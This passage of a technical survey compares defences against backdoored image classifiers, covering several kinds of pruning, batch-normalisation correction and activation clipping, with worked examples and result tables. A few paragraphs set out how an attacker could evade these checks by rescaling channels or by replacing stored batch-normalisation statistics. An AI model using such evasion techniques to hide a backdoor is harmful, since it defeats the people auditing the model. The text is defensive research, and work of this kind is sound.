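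They recorded 256 neurons in the part of the network that chooses actions, over 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view and 1,000 with the goal in view. Many neurons differed significantly between the two conditions, and activations were generally more spread out when the trigger was visible. But the conditions did not use the same scenes with and without the trigger, so some neurons may have reacted to the presence or absence of the goal. Also, with more than 3,000 samples per condition, even small differences can be statistically significant. At a 5% threshold, about 13 of the 256 neurons would pass by chance, and some of the neurons that passed had nearly the same median in both conditions.

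Vyas and colleagues' detector provides better evidence because it compares the agent's activations with those in ordinary episodes. They learned the normal ranges of 64 neurons from 10,000 episodes without the trigger, and flagged an episode when too many activations fell outside those ranges. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy because they come from the best of nine sets of ranges, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds.

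The best-performing range ran from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, so about one ordinary activation in 25 lies outside it. The detector counts the activations above or below this range and ignores how far outside they are. Forty neurons just past their 98th percentile would therefore add forty times as much to the count as one neuron at a hundred times its normal level.

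## Experiments that prune the most sensitive or most active channels

If a backdoor depends on a few channels with unusually large activations, deleting those channels should disable it. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* tested this on a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. The trigger was a small square, which worked on 81.61% of images before pruning.

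The researchers assumed a defender who has test images but doesn't know the trigger. They used an existing search method to reconstruct a trigger for each class, and the one for the true target class looked very similar to the real square. They then pruned the channels in the last convolutional layer whose activations exceeded a threshold. They started the threshold at 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, and gradually lowered it.

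At the starting threshold, the attack success rate was still high. At a threshold of 7, it was 48.42%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 96.91% to 95.21%. At the harsher threshold of 6, the attack still succeeded on 42.99% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 91.38%.

Both of these thresholds are about a fifth of the clean maximum. For this network, that is evidence against the simplest version of the outlier hypothesis, in which a few channels carry the whole backdoor and their activations exceed anything ordinary images produce. It is still possible that the trigger pushes channels far outside their own clean ranges but not outside the layer's. For example, a channel that never passes 2 on clean images could reach 8 with the trigger, and 8 is an ordinary value for the layer.

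Zheng and colleagues retested the method in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, using ResNet-18 networks and a poisoning rate of 10%. It failed on nearly every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 100% for BadNets and above 98% for the blended pattern, WaNet, clean-label poisoning and an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection. Pruning also reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 94.17% to 86.99% with the blended pattern. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, pruning lowered the WaNet network's clean accuracy by 19 points and its attack success rate by 0.14 points.

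The exception was the all-to-all version of BadNets, where the attack success rate fell from 93.89% to 6.67% and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Among other defences, fine-pruning left the success rate at 67%, and adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons most easily disturbed by small changes to their weights, left it at 86%. Neural attention distillation, which retrains a network under the guidance of a fine-tuned copy, cut it to 2%. An all-to-all network has to combine the trigger with evidence of the true class, which might require stronger trigger signals, though this is a guess.

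On clean images, the most active channels are likely to detect ordinary features, while a channel that responds only to the trigger is almost inactive. Fine-pruning therefore removes the least active channels. To find the trigger's channels by their high activation, a defender needs a good imitation of the trigger, which is hard to get when the trigger is a warp or differs from image to image. But a small fixed patch is easy to imitate, as the traffic-sign experiment showed, so this difficulty can't fully explain the failure on BadNets.

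### Channel Lipschitz pruning

Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem with a four-step method that ranks channels by the bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant, which is calculated from the channel's weights.

The first is to merge each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it. For channel $k$, batch normalisation takes the filter's output $z$ and computes

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{z - m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}} + \beta_k,$$

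where $m_k$ and $v_k$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ come from training, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out. This is a linear operation, so it amounts to multiplying the filter's weights by $\gamma_k/\sqrt{v_k}$ and changing the offset. The multiplier can matter more than the weights. With $\gamma_k = 2$ and $v_k = 0.25$, it makes the channel four times as sensitive as its filter suggests.

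Merging can also make a trigger channel look less sensitive. In the earlier example, poisoned images gave a channel a stored variance of 3.25, whereas clean images alone would have given 1. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the merged weights by a factor of 1.8, though training can offset this with a larger $\gamma_k$.

Next, the defender reshapes the channel's weights into a matrix. A filter that reads 64 input channels through a 3-by-3 window has 576 weights, which become 64 rows of nine. The defender then computes the matrix's spectral norm, $\sigma_k$.

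The spectral norm depends on how the weights are arranged as well as how large they are. Take two tiny filters, each with two input channels and two positions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights in each matrix have a total length of 2. The first matrix has a spectral norm of 2 and the second only 1.41, because the second's two rows respond to different patterns. For a 64-by-9 matrix, the spectral norm can be anywhere from a third of the total length to all of it. Two channels whose weights have the same total length can therefore get quite different scores.

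The last step is to prune every channel that satisfies

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the same layer. The defender chooses $u$, the number of standard deviations a channel may stand above the mean.

Every channel in the layer shares the same product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. Including this product would multiply $\sigma_k$, $\mu$ and $s$ by the same factor, so it cancels out of the rule. The remaining terms depend only on the weights and the stored batch-normalisation statistics, so the defender doesn't need to run any images through the network. Pruning a ResNet-18 took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the fastest of the other defences took 12.35 seconds on a GPU.

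### What it removed

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with $u$ set to 3. The average attack success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, with $u$ set to 5, the average attack success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.04 points.

The attacks included the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network. Of these attacks, it's the most likely to depend on a few strong responses, and its success rate fell from 100% to 2.06% on CIFAR-10. The input-aware attack was the most resistant on both datasets.

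The table sets these results beside the 2022 retest of largest-activation pruning. It gives the attack success rate after pruning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, largest activation | CIFAR-10, Lipschitz | Tiny ImageNet, largest activation | Tiny ImageNet, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100% | 1.38% | 90.39% | 0.61% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 6.67% | 1.06% | – | – |
| Clean-label | 98.76% | 2.84% | 23.12% | 0.41% |
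| Blended | 99.77% | 1.90% | 99.85% | 0.74% |
| WaNet | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.84% | 1.57% |
| Input-aware | 88.48% | 9.88% | 86.97% | 8.70% |
| SSBA | – | – | 99.98% | 0.42% |

The large difference suggests that high sensitivity relative to the rest of the layer is a better sign of a backdoor channel than high activation. A filter with large weights tuned to a rare pattern has low activations until that pattern appears. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Lipschitz pruning covers every convolutional layer while the original largest-activation method pruned only the last, and the two sets of experiments didn't always start from the same networks.

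Clean accuracy barely changed, so general damage to the network cannot explain the drop in attack success. The pruned channels must have mattered to these backdoors, though not necessarily because their signals were large. Zheng and colleagues didn't report accuracy on triggered inputs.

The comparison with rival defences is less reliable than the figures for the proposed method. Neural attention distillation and adversarial neuron pruning have the same clean accuracy and attack success rate, to two decimal places, on three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, which looks like a copying error.

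The 1% and 10% labels may also be swapped in the table of results by poisoning rate, which appears in both published versions of the paper and covers rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The rows labelled 1% nearly repeat the main results, which used a rate of 10%. The text gives the clean-label attack a success rate of about 10% after pruning when the poisoning rate is 1%, but the table lists that figure in a row labelled 10%. Either way, pruning left attack success rates between 0.7% and about 10% across five attacks and all three poisoning rates.

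### Choosing the threshold

A lower $u$ prunes more channels. As Zheng and colleagues reduced it from 10, the attack success rate usually collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall, and any value between those two points is a good choice. For the blended pattern, this range included 3 to 5. The range was narrowest for clean-label poisoning, possibly because the sensitive channels in that network stood out less. Near zero, the attack success rate rose back to 100% for some attacks. By then, pruning had ruined the networks, and a ruined network that assigns every image to the target class has a 100% attack success rate.

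Setting $u$ to between 3 and 4 worked for most of the architectures tested, but VGG-16, an older and plainer design, did best at about 9, a setting that failed on the others. This is awkward for a method whose main attraction is that it needs no data, because a defender with no images can't measure clean accuracy while adjusting $u$, and measuring the attack success rate also requires the trigger.

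*MARS* (2025) criticises the method because aggressive pruning lowers accuracy on clean inputs, while cautious pruning leaves the backdoor working. *MARS* is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared network and some may be malicious. It uses a similar Lipschitz score, but only to group the participants' networks and pick out the suspicious ones.

The Lipschitz score was designed for convolutional channels, so the method also needs adapting for networks without them. Tajalli and colleagues left a vision transformer out of their channel measurements for this reason. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses an adapted version as a baseline for models that take both images and text. This version scores each row of an adapter's weight matrix by its length and sets $u$ to 1. If the row lengths followed a bell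 curve, that setting would remove about 16% of the rows, compared with 0.13% at $u = 3$.

### Too many outliers to see

The threshold comes from the same channels it's meant to judge, so outliers raise it. Consider a layer of 64 channels in which the ordinary channels have norms averaging 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the backdoor channels all have norms of 2.0. With one backdoor channel, the layer's mean is

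$$\mu = \frac{63 \times 1.0 + 2.0}{64} = 1.016.$$

The variance has one part from the spread of the ordinary channels and another from the distance between the two groups:

$$s^2 = \tfrac{63}{64}(0.1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{64}\cdot\tfrac{63}{64}(2.0-1.0)^2 = 0.0252.$$

The standard deviation is 0.159, so the threshold at $u = 3$ is about 1.49, and the rule removes the backdoor channel. With more backdoor channels, the same calculation gives a different outcome.

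| Backdoor channels at 2.0 | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold at $u = 3$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.016 | 0.159 | 1.49 | removed |
| 5 | 1.078 | 0.285 | 1.93 | all removed |
| 6 | 1.094 | 0.307 | 2.01 | none removed |
| 8 | 1.125 | 0.344 | 2.16 | none removed |

Making the eight channels more extreme doesn't expose them. If their norms were 20 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to about 22.

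The general limit follows from the same formulas. Let a fraction $f$ of the channels have norm $a + d$ and all the others norm $a$. The mean is $a + fd$, so each outlier is $(1-f)d$ above it, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. In standard deviations, the outliers' distance from the mean is

$$\frac{(1-f)\,d}{d\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

The gap $d$ cancels, so its size doesn't affect the distance. The distance is exactly 3 at $f = 0.1$ and shrinks as $f$ grows. Any spread among the ordinary channels increases the standard deviation and reduces the distance. A group of equal outliers that makes up a tenth or more of a layer can therefore never exceed three standard deviations, however large its norms are. In a layer of 64 channels, seven equal outliers are enough to stay within that limit.

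For any set of scores, the share of values more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean is below $1/(1+u^2)$, by Cantelli's inequality. Lipschitz pruning therefore deletes less than a tenth of a layer's channels at $u = 3$ and less than 4% at $u = 5$. This limit helps protect clean accuracy. It also means that the good results at these settings came from removing a small share of the channels, which is decent evidence that these backdoors depended on few channels in at least some layer.

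A single channel among $K$ can be at most $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 7.9 for $K = 64$. VGG-16's first two convolutional layers have 64 channels each, so the rule cannot prune anything there at $u = 9$. The pruning that disabled the backdoor must therefore have been in the wider layers.

Statisticians call this masking, and the usual remedy is to replace the mean and standard deviation with the median and a measure of typical distance from it. In the example with eight backdoor channels and a bell curve for the other 56, a median-based threshold would be about 1.4, low enough to remove all eight. However, using the median removes the cap on how much of a layer the rule can delete.

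An attacker who can edit the weights can get around the threshold by rescaling channels and compensating in the next layer. Scaling a trigger channel down lowers its score, and scaling several harmless channels up stops the trigger channel from standing out.

Backdoors may also spread across channels without such tricks. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined networks that a user builds on someone else's pre-trained feature extractor. Among the removal methods it considered, only Lipschitz pruning needed no clean data. But it found that the trigger in these networks depends on more dispersed channels than in a network trained from scratch, so the backdoor is harder to find with a layer-by-layer outlier rule.

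### Large weights with little use

Lipschitz pruning treats large weights as a sign of a backdoor, but important ordinary features can need large weights too. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) instead look for channels whose weights are larger than their importance to clean classification would explain.

Their reasoning starts from weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks the weights. Weights that do little to reduce the training error end up small, so in a clean network the size of a channel's weights should roughly track its importance. When some training images are poisoned, weights can also stay large because they help fit those images, so a channel that serves the backdoor should have large weights even if deleting it hardly affects results on clean images.

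Li and colleagues deleted channels one at a time in networks with six kinds of backdoor, and measured how much the error on clean images rose and how much the backdoor weakened. Most backdoor channels had larger weights than clean channels that were equally important for clean images. Some hybrid channels contributed to both clean classification and the backdoor, so pruning every channel the backdoor uses will sometimes reduce accuracy on clean images.

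Without the trigger, the defender can measure a channel's importance only on clean images. The method uses about 500 clean images and works in three stages.

1. **Suppression.** The defender trains a copy of the network to get clean images wrong while penalising large weights. This shrinks the weights used for clean classification faster than those used for the backdoor.
2. **Penalty.** Each channel $k$ in the copy gets a multiplier $m_k$ between 0 and 1. The defender adjusts the multipliers to minimise the clean error plus a charge for weight size, $\lambda \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert m_k$.
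3. **Preservation.** In the original network, each channel gets a multiplier between 1 and 2, and the defender raises the multipliers as far as possible without harming clean classification. Channels that matter to clean images end up with high values.

The defender then adds the two multipliers for each channel and prunes the channels with the lowest totals, 30 per network in the experiments.

The penalty in the second stage favours removing channels whose weights are large relative to their effect on the clean error. Li and colleagues set its coefficient $\lambda$ to 0.0005, so switching off a channel with weights of length 2 reduces the penalty by 0.001, and switching off one of length 1 reduces it by 0.0005. If losing either channel would raise the clean error by 0.0007, the optimisation switches off the larger one and keeps the smaller.

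On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 99.4% to 4.0%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points, calculated from the individual results. The paper reports a loss of 2.19 points, but its average for the unpruned networks doesn't match the individual results. In the same comparison, Lipschitz pruning left an average attack success rate of 21%, because three of the attacks still worked about 60% of the time.

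The penalty stage alone was enough to remove BadNets and WaNet, but it could not fully remove DFST or LIRA, an attack with a learned, barely visible trigger. Li and colleagues say the backdoor channels in the DFST and LIRA networks may have small weights, which makes them look like the many redundant channels in any network. Suppression helps by shrinking the clean channels around them, but even the full method left DFST working on 20% of triggered images and LIRA on 10%. If Li and colleagues are right, backdoor channels often have unusually large weights, but not always.

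The method is also less effective when the attacker poisons very little data. With 250 poisoned images, it left BadNets with a success rate of 10% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. It reduced the success rate of the all-to-all version only from 64% to 44%. Li and colleagues attribute this to backdoor neurons being harder to distinguish from clean ones when the poisoning rate is low.

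## Experiments that prune neurons by their pre-activation distribution

A channel can have ordinary weights and moderate activations and still behave differently when the trigger is present. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng and colleagues looked for such differences in the pre-activations, because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. They reduced each channel's map to its largest value, which gave one number per channel for each image.

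They plotted the pre-activations of a backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images with and without the trigger. They defined a backdoor channel as one whose removal clearly reduces the error on triggered images. The clean and triggered values nearly coincided in a single hump in ordinary channels but formed two separate humps in backdoor channels.

As in *UNIT*, the plots are of selected channels, so they don't establish how common the pattern is.

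### The mixture assumption

Both of Zheng and colleagues' pruning methods assume that each channel's pre-activation $z_k$, taken over the poisoned training set, follows a mixture of two Gaussians:

$$z_k \sim (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance on clean images, and $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ are those on triggered images. In ordinary channels the two Gaussians nearly coincide, while in backdoor channels their means are far apart. Zheng and colleagues base this claim on observation and say their methods work only when it holds.

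The assumption can fail even on clean images. If a channel in a late layer detects ships, its pre-activation distribution will have one hump for ships and another for everything else. If a tenth of the training images are ships, this distribution can look exactly like that of a backdoor channel at a 10% poisoning rate.

### Entropy-based pruning

A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the two humps directly. Zheng and colleagues do this with differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

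$$h(p) = -\int p(z)\ln p(z)\,dz.$$

For each channel, the defender subtracts the mean from the pre-activations, divides by the standard deviation and estimates the entropy of the result. The defender then prunes every channel whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the average for its layer.

The method works because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Let $p$ be any distribution and $g$ the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of $g$ is a quadratic function of $z$, so its average depends only on the mean and variance and is the same under $p$ as under $g$. It follows that

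$$h(g) - h(p) = \int p(z)\ln\frac{p(z)}{g(z)}\,dz \ge 0.$$

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $g$, which is positive unless the two distributions are identical. A channel whose pre-activation distribution has two humps therefore has lower entropy than a Gaussian channel with the same variance.

Suppose a channel's values follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on clean images and $\mathcal{N}(4,1)$ on triggered ones, and 10% of the images carry the trigger. The mixture has a variance of 2.44. Its entropy is about 1.26 after standardisation, compared with 1.42 for a standard Gaussian. Without standardisation, its entropy would be about 1.71, because the second peak widens the distribution, and the backdoor channel would look less suspicious than an ordinary one. At a 1% poisoning rate, the standardised entropy is about 1.39, which is much harder to distinguish from 1.42.

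The ship detector would have the same low entropy as the backdoor channel, so some false positives are expected. Zheng and colleagues plotted each channel's entropy against its importance to the backdoor and found that the method had selected the most important channels along with some harmless ones.

### Batch-statistics pruning

A defender with only a few clean images can't see the second hump, but it affects the mean $\tilde\mu_k$ and variance $\tilde\sigma_k^2$ that batch normalisation stored during training. The defender computes the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ on clean images and measures the mismatch by treating both distributions as Gaussian:

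$$D_k = \ln\frac{\tilde\sigma_k}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \tilde\mu_k)^2}{2\tilde\sigma_k^2} - \frac12.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians, which is zero when the statistics agree. The defender prunes channels whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. This rule does not prune the ship detector, provided the defender's clean images contain the usual share of ships.

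In the same example, poisoning 10% of the images gives a stored mean of 0.4 and a stored variance of 2.44. The divergence is

$$\tfrac12\ln 2.44 + \frac{1 + 0.16}{4.88} - \tfrac12 \approx 0.18.$$

With 1% of the images poisoned, the stored mean is 0.04, the stored variance is 1.16 and the divergence is about 0.006. When poisoning is rare, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the poisoning rate, so an attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned images changes the statistics very little.

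A small clean sample makes a weak trace harder to find. With $n$ independent clean values, sampling error alone gives the divergences of ordinary channels a mean and standard deviation of about $1/n$, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about $4/n$. With 500 values, the threshold is 0.008, and the rule would often miss the channel with 1% poisoning. With ten values, it is 0.4, which is too high to catch the channel even with 10% poisoning.

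Real convolutional layers provide more data than this suggests, because batch normalisation computes its statistics over every position in the feature map, not just the largest value. One image can supply dozens of values, though neighbouring values are correlated. But a small patch may affect only a few positions. If the trigger changes one position in sixteen, a 10% poisoning rate shifts only about 0.6% of the values.

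The formula also depends on honest records. An attacker who supplies the trained network can replace the stored statistics with clean ones and adjust the layer's scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to compensate:

$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\tilde\sigma_k}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu_k - \tilde\mu_k}{\tilde\sigma_k}.$$

In the example with 10% poisoning, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The attacker stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and sets $\gamma'$ to 0.64 and $\beta'$ to −0.256. A value of 4 still produces 2.30, but the divergence is now zero. The check is therefore reliable only if the trainer was honest and the poison entered through the data. This is a problem because a defender who has the network but not the training set has often received the network from someone else.

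### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 networks trained with 10% of the data poisoned. They set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny ImageNet. For batch-statistics pruning, they used 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates. Refool is the attack whose trigger imitates a reflection.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | Entropy | Batch statistics | Tiny ImageNet, before | Entropy | Batch statistics |
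|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100% | 0.86% | 1.60% | 97.38% | 0.86% | 1.60% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89% | 0.61% | 0.72% | – | – | – |
| Clean-label | 98.83% | 0.91% | 7.03% | 56.58% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| WaNet | 99.67% | 2.80% | 3.39% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 2.24% | 2.71% | 99.83% | 0.69% | 0.85% |
| Refool | 98.40% | 8.90% | 6.48% | 80.61% | 17.07% | 23.79% |
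| Input-aware | 97.91% | 0.94% | 0.64% | 98.28% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 99.78% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

These success rates are much lower than those left by largest-activation pruning in the same comparison, except on all-to-all BadNets, where largest-activation pruning also did fairly well. According to the paper's text, the remaining success rate on CIFAR-10 is below 1%, but in its table this holds for only four of the seven attacks with entropy pruning and two with batch statistics. The results for one-target BadNets are identical on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which may be a copying error. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.3 points on Tiny ImageNet.

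Refool was the hardest attack to remove on both datasets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its clean and triggered distributions are closer together, and a test with fewer clean images supports this. Batch-statistics pruning removed BadNets, clean-label and blended backdoors with just ten clean images, an average of one per CIFAR-10 class, but clearly needed more for Refool. Ten images may have been enough partly because each map supplies many values, but the result also suggests that the shifts in those networks were large.

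They also counted how many channels each method had to prune before the attack success rate fell below 10%. A ResNet-18 has several thousand channels.

| Attack | Entropy | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 2 | 3 |
| Blended | 2 | 2 |
| Input-aware | 10 | 6 |
| WaNet | 43 | 13 |
| Clean-label | 19 | 71 |
| Refool | 79 | 6 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed in these tests. The small counts of pruned channels are some of the best evidence that a backdoor can depend on very few channels, even when the trigger covers the whole image, as the blended pattern does. The larger counts are harder to interpret. Pruning six channels chosen by batch statistics was enough for Refool, so most of the 79 chosen by entropy were probably unnecessary.

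### Rare poisoning and unusual images

Poisoning only a small share of the data weakened the pruning methods less than the worked example suggests. With 1% of the data poisoned, batch-statistics pruning still reduced the success rate of all-to-all BadNets from 89% to 8% and that of the input-aware attack from 64% to 4%. Refool's success rate was still 21% after batch-statistics pruning and 24% after entropy pruning.

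One possible explanation is that the network separates the humps more widely when fewer training examples contain the trigger. In the example, raising the distance between the means from 4 to about 12.6 would bring the divergence at 1% back to 0.17. Tajalli and colleagues found that BadNets caused larger maximum changes at 0.3% poisoning than at 5%, which fits this explanation, but neither experiment tests it directly.

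Other pruning methods do worse under heavy poisoning. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, compared defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that the attack success rate after Lipschitz pruning mostly rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor when more data is poisoned. Batch-statistics pruning would have the same problem if enough channels shifted, since its threshold also comes from the layer's own mean and standard deviation, but heavy poisoning makes each mismatch easier to see.

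Batch statistics can also differ from the stored statistics because the defender's images differ from the training images. To test this, Zheng and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with images distorted by colour changes with rotation, speckled noise, warping or artificial snow. The attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with both methods. Clean accuracy after batch-statistics pruning fell most with snow, from 93.60% to 90.99%. The results appear to cover only BadNets, and 90% of the images were undistorted, so a defender whose clean images came from a different camera could get worse results.

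Good results in a method's own paper don't always carry over to other settings. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 18 defences, including batch-statistics pruning, and tested 16 of them in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer defences were not substantially better or more consistent than two early methods.

### Moving the distribution back

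Pruning a channel also removes whatever it contributes to ordinary classification. In *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead use a four-step method that keeps every channel and undoes the shift in distribution.

1. An existing detector searches for a trigger that sends images from one class to another. It does this for every pair of classes and flags the pairs for which an unusually small trigger is enough.
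2. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images from the flagged source classes.
3. For each neuron, the defender compares histograms of its values with and without the reconstructed trigger.
4. The defender makes a copy of the network and adjusts it until the triggered histograms match the clean ones as closely as possible.

The adjustment to a value $z$ has the general form

$$h(z) = \max\!\left\{\min\!\left\{\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\,\omega\right\},\,\upsilon\right\},$$

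where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ shift and rescale the value, and $\omega$ and $\upsilon$ are upper and lower limits. In the main experiments, however, Li and colleagues changed only the means and standard deviations stored by batch normalisation, fewer than 10,000 numbers in a ResNet-18. The weights stayed the same.

In the running example, the corrected copy would subtract 4 from the channel. This correction suits triggered images but would be badly wrong for clean ones, so the defender also keeps the original network and uses it to classify each image first. If the original network predicts a flagged target class, the corrected copy classifies the image again, and the defender uses the copy's prediction.

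### Why undoing the shift should work

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified network that has a hidden layer with batch normalisation but no ReLU, and two classes with Gaussian inputs. In the theorem, $\alpha$ measures how much of the shift remains, from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). They prove that accuracy on triggered inputs falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises. The proof assumes that the network misclassifies fewer than half the clean inputs in each class, that the attack works more than half the time and that the trigger doesn't make the inputs more variable.

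The proof is simplest when clean and triggered inputs vary equally. Let $M$ be the true class's average lead over the target class on clean inputs, $S$ the standard deviation of that lead, and $D$ the amount by which the trigger reduces it. The network is linear, so a partial correction leaves an average lead of $M - \alpha D$, and accuracy on triggered inputs is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{M - \alpha D}{S}\right),$$

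where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below $x$. Since the attack succeeds, $D$ must be positive, and accuracy falls as $\alpha$ rises. In the stop-sign example, the sticker turned a lead of 8 into a deficit of 4, so $D$ is 12. If $S$ is 4, accuracy is 16% with no correction, 69% with half the shift removed and 98% with all of it removed.

The theorem is less informative about deep networks. In the linear case with equal variances, matching the distributions means subtracting exactly what the trigger added, but with ReLU and many layers, a neuron can have the right histogram while responding to the wrong images. For example, if a trigger made the ship detector respond to frogs instead of ships, and the two classes were equally common, the histogram would not change. Only experiments can show whether matching histograms is enough in practice.

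### What the correction achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images and averaged the results over five attacks for each type of trigger. An earlier version of the work, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), also gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and triggered activations in the layer before the output. The table combines the two sets of results for attacks with one target class.

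| Trigger | Divergence, clean network | Backdoored | Corrected | Attack success, before | After | Accuracy on triggered inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.029 | 95.7% | 1.4% | 88.4% |
| Chessboard | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.014 | 96.9% | 1.3% | 87.9% |
| Single pixel | 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.015 | 89.1% | 1.0% | 88.6% |
| WaNet | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.039 | 91.5% | 0.4% | 85.3% |

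The divergence was tiny in clean networks, so the triggers barely disturb a network that hasn't learned them. Accuracy on triggered inputs recovered to within a few points of clean accuracy, which stayed around 90%. In all-to-all attacks, clean accuracy fell by up to 4.9 points, probably because every class is a target and the corrected copy has to check far more clean images.

This correction tests the displacement more directly than pruning can, because it leaves the channels and their weights in place. Moving the channels' values back was enough to recover the true class. But the correction adjusts every channel at once, so it can't show whether the backdoor depended on a few large shifts or many small ones.

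Recovery was poorer for two triggers that spread a strong pattern across the whole image. The attack using the blended pattern still succeeded 13% of the time, and the network classified only 63% of triggered images correctly. For a pattern of faint wave-like stripes, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.6%, but the network classified only 34% of triggered images correctly. Shifting and rescaling each channel evidently doesn't restore all the information that such a trigger disturbs.

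A smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence, fine-tunes the network on images that carry the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. It reduced the BadNets divergence to 0.0045, compared with 0.029 for correction. Yet its accuracy on triggered inputs was 85.3%, about three points lower than correction's. Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning millions of weights on too little data, which also lowered clean accuracy. With ten clean images per class, the attack succeeded 25% of the time after Neural Cleanse and 2% after correction.

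Correction can't start without a usable reconstruction of the trigger. The detector's standard threshold worked for most attacks, but Li and colleagues had to lower it from 7 to 3 to detect WaNet. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect would have less reason to choose 3.

### Displacement without extreme size

Neither pruning score depends on the scale of a channel's values. Entropy pruning divides the values by their standard deviation before measuring entropy. In the batch-statistics formula, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by 100 leaves the divergence unchanged. Both scores reflect how far the trigger moves a channel relative to its usual spread.

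The entropy and the divergence also don't depend on the direction of the shift. If the trigger lowered the example channel from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ to $\mathcal{N}(-4,1)$, both would be the same as before, but the channel's output after ReLU would almost always be zero. This could still help the attacker if the channel normally supported the true class, and a cap on large activations would not prevent it.

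The chessboard trigger produced more than twice the divergence of the BadNets patch in Li and colleagues' networks, but Wang and colleagues found in their own networks that it barely raises the largest activations. A trigger can therefore shift activations without making the largest ones much larger, so successful pruning by distribution supports the view that triggers shift some channels but is weak evidence that those channels reach extreme values.

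A cap may also leave most of an upward shift in place. In the running example, the largest of 1,000 clean values would typically be about 3.2. Capping the channel at that value would lower its average on triggered images from 4 to about 3.1, removing only around a fifth of the shift.

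## Experiments that clip activations

Activation clipping keeps every channel but caps its output. Suppose the source class leads the target class by 6 before counting one last channel, which adds 0.8 to the target's score for each unit of activation. On clean images, this channel never goes above 3. The trigger raises it to 12, so it adds 9.6 and the target class wins by 3.6. With a bound of 3, it adds only 2.4 and the source class wins by 3.6.

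Now suppose the trigger raises ten channels from 2 to 2.9, each with the same outgoing weight of 0.8. The source class leads by 6 when all ten are at 2. The increases add $10 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 7.2$, so the target class then leads by 1.2. A bound of 3 removes nothing because none of the channels reaches it.

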